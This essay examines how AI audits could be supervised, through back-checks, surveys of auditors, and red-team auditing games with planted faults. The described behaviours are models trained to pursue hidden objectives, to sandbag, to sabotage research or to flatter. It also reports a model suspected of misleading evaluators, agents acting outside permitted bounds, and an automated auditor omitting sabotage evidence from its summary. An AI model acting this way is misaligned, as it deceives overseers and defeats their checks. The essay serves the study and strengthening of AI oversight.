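Brundage and colleagues modelled their proposed "auditor of auditors" on this board, but they want the new body to innovate as fast as private companies. In the meantime, they suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for independent, public analysis of how good existing audits are. Investors and insurers seem the best funders because they lose money if an audit is wrong, whereas AI companies would be paying for assessments of their own auditors.

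Copying the accounting board would bring inspection to AI auditing but leave developers free to choose and pay their auditors. The reform in Gujarat changed inspection, choice and payment together, so nobody knows whether inspection alone would have been enough. Brundage and colleagues recognise the problem and call for standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

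Sampling is less effective for AI audits because there are so few of them. If an auditor does two audits a year and the supervisor back-checks 20% of all audits, the auditor has a 26% chance of going three years without a back-check. But with so few audits, the supervisor could afford to check them all. Brundage and colleagues give a lowest price of roughly a million dollars for an audit that provides moderate assurance. At that price, back-checking ten audits a year would cost five million dollars if each check cost half as much as the audit, which is very little for the companies involved. The bigger drawback is that a second team would see every developer's secrets.

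For the supervisor to check an audit, developers would also have to keep the exact version of the model that was tested, and auditors would have to keep their prompts, code and notes. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI locked away the main model involved, so a second team couldn't reproduce its behaviour. That team could still reread the transcripts that METR used, perhaps with an AI model from another company, since METR worried that OpenAI's model had misled it. Even with all this evidence, two auditors could agree and both be wrong, which is one reason to test auditors with planted faults.

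In a 2022 study by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, auditors were not keen on this kind of supervision. The study drew on ten interviews with leading figures and a survey of 152 people in or near the field, 56 of whom had taken part in an audit. When respondents ranked 13 possible regulations, 75 put accreditation of auditors last. A central body to oversee AI systems was also among the three least popular options, and 73% of respondents preferred several agencies with expertise in different industries.

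The ranking shows that these people wanted other things more than accreditation, above all a law requiring audits, but not that they opposed accreditation. Most respondents were also from the United States, and the survey came before most of today's frontier audits. Costanza-Chock and colleagues still recommended that someone formally evaluate auditors, and perhaps accredit them, because many auditors doubted that their peers were rigorous. They warned that accreditation could become a rubber stamp or shut out journalists and community groups. A supervisor could avoid shutting these groups out by publishing what its back-checks find while still letting anyone do audits that need no privileged access.

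Back-checks would be much harder without common methods, and in a 2022 survey only 7% of auditors said they used a standard framework and set of tools. Secrecy was another obstacle. In the same survey, 82% supported a legal duty to disclose at least some audit results, but when the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their work, only seven shared any documentation and four shared results. Cathy O'Neil, who runs an auditing firm, said that clients wouldn't hire her if she insisted on disclosure. A law requiring every auditor to disclose would remove that disadvantage.

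The auditors whom several respondents named as the best had all published at least one audit. This is only weak evidence that publishing makes auditors better, since people are more likely to have heard of auditors who publish. Two of these auditors, Raji and Buolamwini, also co-wrote the study.

Even honest auditors often had little effect. In the survey, 80% had recommended changes that the company didn't make, and 65% couldn't get a commitment to fix problems by a set time. In Gujarat, the regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, and the plants most at risk of losing it were the ones that cleaned up.

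## Red teams: testing the audit with planted faults and simulated abuse

A back-check compares one auditor's answer with another's, so it can miss a fault that both overlook. An examiner who plants a fault in a model knows the right answer and can see whether the auditor reaches it. This is a job for a red team, a group assigned to attack or deceive a system to find its weaknesses.

A red team can test an AI audit in three ways. It can plant a fault and check whether auditors find it, play a dishonest developer who tries to mislead them, or play a dishonest auditor who tries to abuse the access. Researchers have run several tests with planted faults since 2025. They have only partly tested deception by developers. Red teams have built models to defeat auditors, and Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who substitutes answers, but nobody seems to have published a test that feeds false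 records to auditors working inside a real company. Tests of whether auditors would abuse their access appear to be only proposals so far, although banks and security teams run similar exercises on their own staff.

### How an auditing game works

Most tests with planted faults take the form of an auditing game, in which a "blue team" of auditors looks for a fault without knowing what it is. A typical game has five steps:

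1. The red team trains a model to have a specific fault, such as favouring one country's interests, and measures how often the model shows it.
2. In the better games, the red team also prepares clean models, so that an auditor who suspects everything scores badly.
3. A referee sets the blue team's access, tools and time, and decides beforehand what counts as finding the fault.
4. The blue team investigates and submits its verdicts, with evidence and a probability for each.
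5. The referee scores the verdicts, and both teams then work out which methods helped or could have helped.

### The hidden-objective game of 2025

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known game, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their red team trained a language model to exploit the mistakes of reward models, the software that scores a model's answers during training. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later rebuilt the model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Their version shows the habits this training produced, such as adding needless decimal places, recommending films and urging people to vote. An auditor might notice any of these habits, but a team had to find the objective behind them to win.

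Four human teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data found the objective, but the team that could only use the model through an interface did not.

This result only weakly supports deeper access. If access had made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the interface team. The successful teams also had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

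Humans can't replay a game once they know the answer, and there are too few experts to run many games. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore had AI agents play this game repeatedly. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and a system that pooled many agents' findings did so 42% of the time. Tools for reading the model's internals and for searching its training data were both key to winning, which suggests that they helped the human teams too. Anthropic used this game to develop the agents, so they might do worse on a new one.

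### Later games and collections of test models

The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder game, in which the blue team had to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on some tests (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). Two of the five models were sandbagging. The other three were harmless, though two of them had odd habits, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning. To win outright, the blue team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagging model and no more than 50% to each harmless one, with evidence the referee could follow.

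The blue team first spent 160 person-hours on the five models without being allowed to train them, and judged one correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and declared only one model fit to deploy, which was a sandbagger. After 80 more person-hours, with permission to train the models, it judged two correctly, fewer than the 2.5 that coin tosses would have averaged.

Permission to train the models still helped. Training on a single correct answer to a task brought both sandbaggers up to full performance on that task. But it improved some of the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The blue team ran out of time to try this on every task, and Taylor and colleagues think the team would probably have caught the second sandbagger if it had. Training may therefore be more useful for finding out what a model can do than for determining whether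 the model was hiding it.

Anthropic's own auditors did much better on an easier problem. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's audit on three models that sabotaged the company's work and two that did not. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 test conversations with the models. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then reviewed the results and identified all five models correctly within two hours. The automated auditor alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two but left out this evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations.

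The red team did not train these saboteurs to hide, so the result shows only that the audit can catch blatant sabotage. The company was also testing its own audit.

Single games like these are too small to compare methods. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released *AuditBench*, a set of 56 test models with 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which automatically tries many varied prompts.

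No tool for reading internals did as well as that one, though some helped on certain models. This result supports deep access less strongly than the 2025 game did, but the investigating agent was a small model that often used its tools badly and had no training data to search.

New tools could make the agent worse at finding some behaviours. With summaries from an automated tester, it noticed excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but a bias towards animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. The drop was partly because the agent relied on the summaries instead of exploring for itself.

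The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the test models. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. A claim that an auditor "finds half of planted faults" therefore means little unless it specifies which faults and which models.

Some planted faults may also barely show in a model's behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts that should trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed, so an auditor who found nothing wrong with one of the other six might have been right.

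Two experiments from November 2026 used faults in models other than language models. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted errors in models that predict how stroke patients will fare, such as a predicted risk that was too low for one group of patients. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times using only queries. It found the planted error in nearly every run, but so did a simple script written for the purpose.

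The other experiment is closer to the work of an auditor with outside-the-box access, who has to decide, among other things, whether to believe a company's internal research. For *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had a researcher carry out ten projects honestly and then redo them with sabotage that changed the main conclusion. Human auditors had up to 90 minutes per project, the complete record, AI assistance and the ability to rerun the experiments. Their AUROC was 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5, and they fully identified only 17% of the planted flaws they encountered. The best AI auditor on this measure, Claude Fable 5.1, fully identified 32% without being able to run experiments. No human or AI auditor found any of the flaws in the attacks that the saboteur had rated hardest to catch.

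| Exercise | What the auditors examined | Faults found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | One faulty model, four teams | Three teams found it | Not measured, no clean model |
| Taylor and colleagues, without training | Two faulty models, three clean | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, with training | The same five models | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Three faulty models, two clean | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
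| Sheshadri and colleagues, AuditBench | 56 faulty models | 35.5% of runs with conversation alone, 58.0% with the best tool | Not measured, no clean models |
| Liu and Yang | 24 faulty models, eight clean | 69 of 72 runs | 21 of 24 runs on clean models reported a problem |
| Shenoy and colleagues, human auditors | 12 sabotaged research records, ten honest | 51% of audits flagged the sabotage | 31% of audits of honest records |

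### False alarms

Faults are probably far more common in these exercises than in practice, which makes false alarms look less serious than they are. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 research records are sabotaged, and that auditors perform as they did in the study by Shenoy and colleagues. They would flag 51 of the 100 sabotaged records and 3,069 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 1.6% of the flagged records would be sabotaged, and somebody would have to investigate all 3,120 to identify those 51.

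The risk of a false alarm also grows with repeated audits. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) simulates such audits, including some of an honest developer whose reported figures vary by chance. Each check had about a 5% chance of wrongly accusing the developer. Over four audits, the chance of at least one false accusation was between 16.5% and 19.5%, close to the expected $1 - 0.95^4 = 18.5\%$. Requiring stronger evidence at each audit reduced this chance to 6.5% or less, but would also let more real cheating through.

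An auditor can reduce the time spent checking false alarms by ranking the problems it reports. GPT-6 Astra reported 1,089 problems that Liu and Yang could check, and 60% of these reports failed the check. Most of the failed reports described something real but small, and about 15% of all the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. But when the AI found the planted error, it nearly always listed it first, so a reader who checked only the top item on each list would have caught nearly all the planted errors it found.

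### If an auditor finds nine out of ten

Suppose an auditor finds nine of ten planted faults. If the ten are independent examples of one kind of fault, the 95% confidence interval for the auditor's detection rate runs from about 55% to 99.7%. Finding 90 of 100 would narrow it to between 82% and 95%.

Repeating the audit on the same faults may add very little. If an auditor examines each fault $m$ times and the results have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ audits are worth only

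$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. In Liu and Yang's experiment the three runs on each faulty model always agreed, so $\rho$ was 1 and the 72 runs counted as 24. The interval around the 96% success rate therefore went down to 80%. AuditBench has thousands of runs but only 14 behaviours, so it has a similar limit.

Software engineers use planted faults to estimate the number of natural ones, a method called error seeding. Suppose the auditor who found nine of ten planted faults also found 18 natural ones. If natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones, there are about $18/0.9 = 20$ of them, and the auditor missed two. If the auditor's true detection rate is at the bottom of the confidence interval, there are about 32, and the auditor missed 14.

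The assumption that planted and natural faults are equally easy to find matters more than the sample size. If the auditor finds only 45% of natural faults, the 18 it found imply a total of 40, so it missed 22. Planting another thousand faults of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones because a red team can plant only what it thinks of, and auditors from the same small field will probably think of the same things. Liu and Yang told GPT-6 Astra which three kinds of problem to report, and the errors they planted were large. It missed only one, which was the smallest of its kind. Sheshadri and colleagues say that a behaviour planted through narrow training may leave clearer traces than a fault that emerges across a model's whole training.

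The bias can also go the other way. In the UK game, the red team built its models specifically to defeat the auditors, whereas accidental faults aren't designed to evade detection. A test like that is better evidence of how well auditors would catch a malicious developer than of how well they would catch an honest developer's mistake.

Developers could reduce this problem by using natural faults they already know about. If a company discovers that an old checkpoint misbehaves, it can keep the checkpoint and give it to an auditor who hasn't heard about the fault. Red teams could also ask people outside the field, such as fraud investigators, to propose faults.

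Auditors also behave differently when they know they are being tested. Shenoy and colleagues told their auditors that each record had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. An auditor in ordinary work might go a year without meeting a serious fault and stop expecting one. Airport security has the same problem, and some airports respond by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real bags. A referee could similarly slip a faulty model in among the real checkpoints a developer supplies. The auditor would know that this happens sometimes, but not when. The referee would have to remove the planted fault from the auditor's findings before anyone published or acted on them.

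Public test sets such as AuditBench are less suitable for surprise tests because auditors can study them beforehand and an AI auditor's training data may include text about them.

Because of these problems, failing a test is usually more informative than passing it. An auditor that misses blatant sabotage has a problem, even if natural faults look different. An auditor that catches it has met a minimum standard, which would suit a licensing exam, but this is only weak evidence that it would notice a subtle fault of a kind nobody has planted.

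### Testing the controls on access

Planted faults test what auditors can find, but not what they could steal or break. A red team could test for theft and damage by adapting three ordinary practices from security and finance. The developer and the audit firm would first authorise the exercise in writing. A small control group, led by an independent referee, would know about the exercise and be able to stop it at any time. The red team would use only dummy files and simulated targets, because the accidents of July 2026 showed how easily a test can reach real ones.

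**Canary documents**, such as an invented memo about a training method, look valuable but contain no real secrets. If somebody copies one or its contents turn up at a rival, the developer knows there has been a leak. If each auditor's copy is slightly different, the developer can also tell whose copy it was.

Suppose the referee hides ten canaries among 1,000 files. An auditor who copies 200 files at random has an 89% chance ($1 - 0.8^{10}$) of taking at least one canary, but an auditor who copies ten has about a 10% chance. Canaries therefore work much better against bulk copying than against someone who steals a few chosen files or memorises a page.

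Canaries for auditors should differ from those for employees. An employee who opens a file unrelated to their job looks suspicious, but auditors should read widely, so only copying or using the file should raise an alarm. An auditor might also mistake the invented memo for evidence, so the canaries should have nothing to do with the audit's questions, and the referee should check the draft report for any that got in.

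Auditors can use canaries to check the developer too. They could add a few invented questions to a secret test set, or a false remark to their private notes. If the developer's staff later seem to know about these, or its next model's answers seem to draw on them, someone has probably read material that the developer promised not to look at.

**Log review** tests the people and software that watch for misuse. The referee adds records of invented violations, such as a large download or a query outside the audit's scope, to a copy of the activity logs and measures how many the reviewers notice, how long they take, and how often they accuse someone who did nothing wrong. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's agents were outside their permitted bounds for up to three days before staff noticed. A drill might have revealed that delay while it was still harmless.

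In an **authorised insider exercise**, a member of the audit team attempts forbidden acts from a list agreed with the referee. These could include taking a dummy weights file out of a secure room, borrowing a colleague's login, or using an unprotected model to attack a simulated target outside the audit's scope. The referee records whether a technical barrier stops each attempt, whether a colleague reports it, and how quickly the developer cuts off access. The referee can also check whether the audit firm would have warned the victims in time.

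Even if 20 attempts all fail, the referee can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of such attempts would succeed, and a real thief might try something that wasn't on the list. But a successful attempt gives the developer a specific weakness to fix.

### Time, trust and another privileged group

The first objection is that good auditors are scarce and should spend their time on real models. The blue team in the UK game had 280 person-hours, including a trial round, which is seven weeks of work for one person. That is about 7% of a six-person team's time over four months, which seems a reasonable amount to spend on learning that its methods don't work. It's far too much for an evaluator who has one week before a release. Audit firms could hold most games between engagements and have AI agents play the routine ones. People would still need to play some, since Anthropic's automated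 auditor missed saboteurs that a human caught.

Secret exercises could also damage employees' trust in auditors. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, its employees had reason to worry about what they tell auditors. If a red team posed as auditors to see who would reveal too much, honest employees might stop talking to the real ones. It would be safer not to deceive the developer's staff, to announce the programme but not its dates, and to respond to an auditor's first failure in a drill with training rather than dismissal.

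A developer could also misuse the exercises, for example by staging a breach to discredit an auditor it dislikes. To guard against this, the referee can keep a sealed list of every planted event, written before the exercise starts. The referee can then check whether an accusation is based on a planted event, and others can reject a developer's claim that an unlisted event was only a drill.

The objection about privileged access is harder to answer. A realistic exercise inside a developer gives yet more people access to its secrets. By the earlier estimate, four red-team members as trustworthy as employees raise the risk of a leak by 0.4% if 1,000 employees know the secret, but by 13% if only 30 do. The red team also learns which faults the auditors miss, and this knowledge would be very useful to a dishonest developer or anyone else who wanted to evade an audit.

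The UK game and AuditBench avoided the first of these risks by using models with published weights. Such models are probably good enough for comparing auditors' methods, and red teams can publish detection rates while keeping their current faults secret. They can't be used to test how an audit works on a frontier model with the developer's own tools and records. To test that, a developer could have its own staff plant the faults, as Anthropic did with its saboteurs, so that no outsider gains access. But the developer would have a reason to choose faults that its auditors will easily find, so the referee should specify what to plant.
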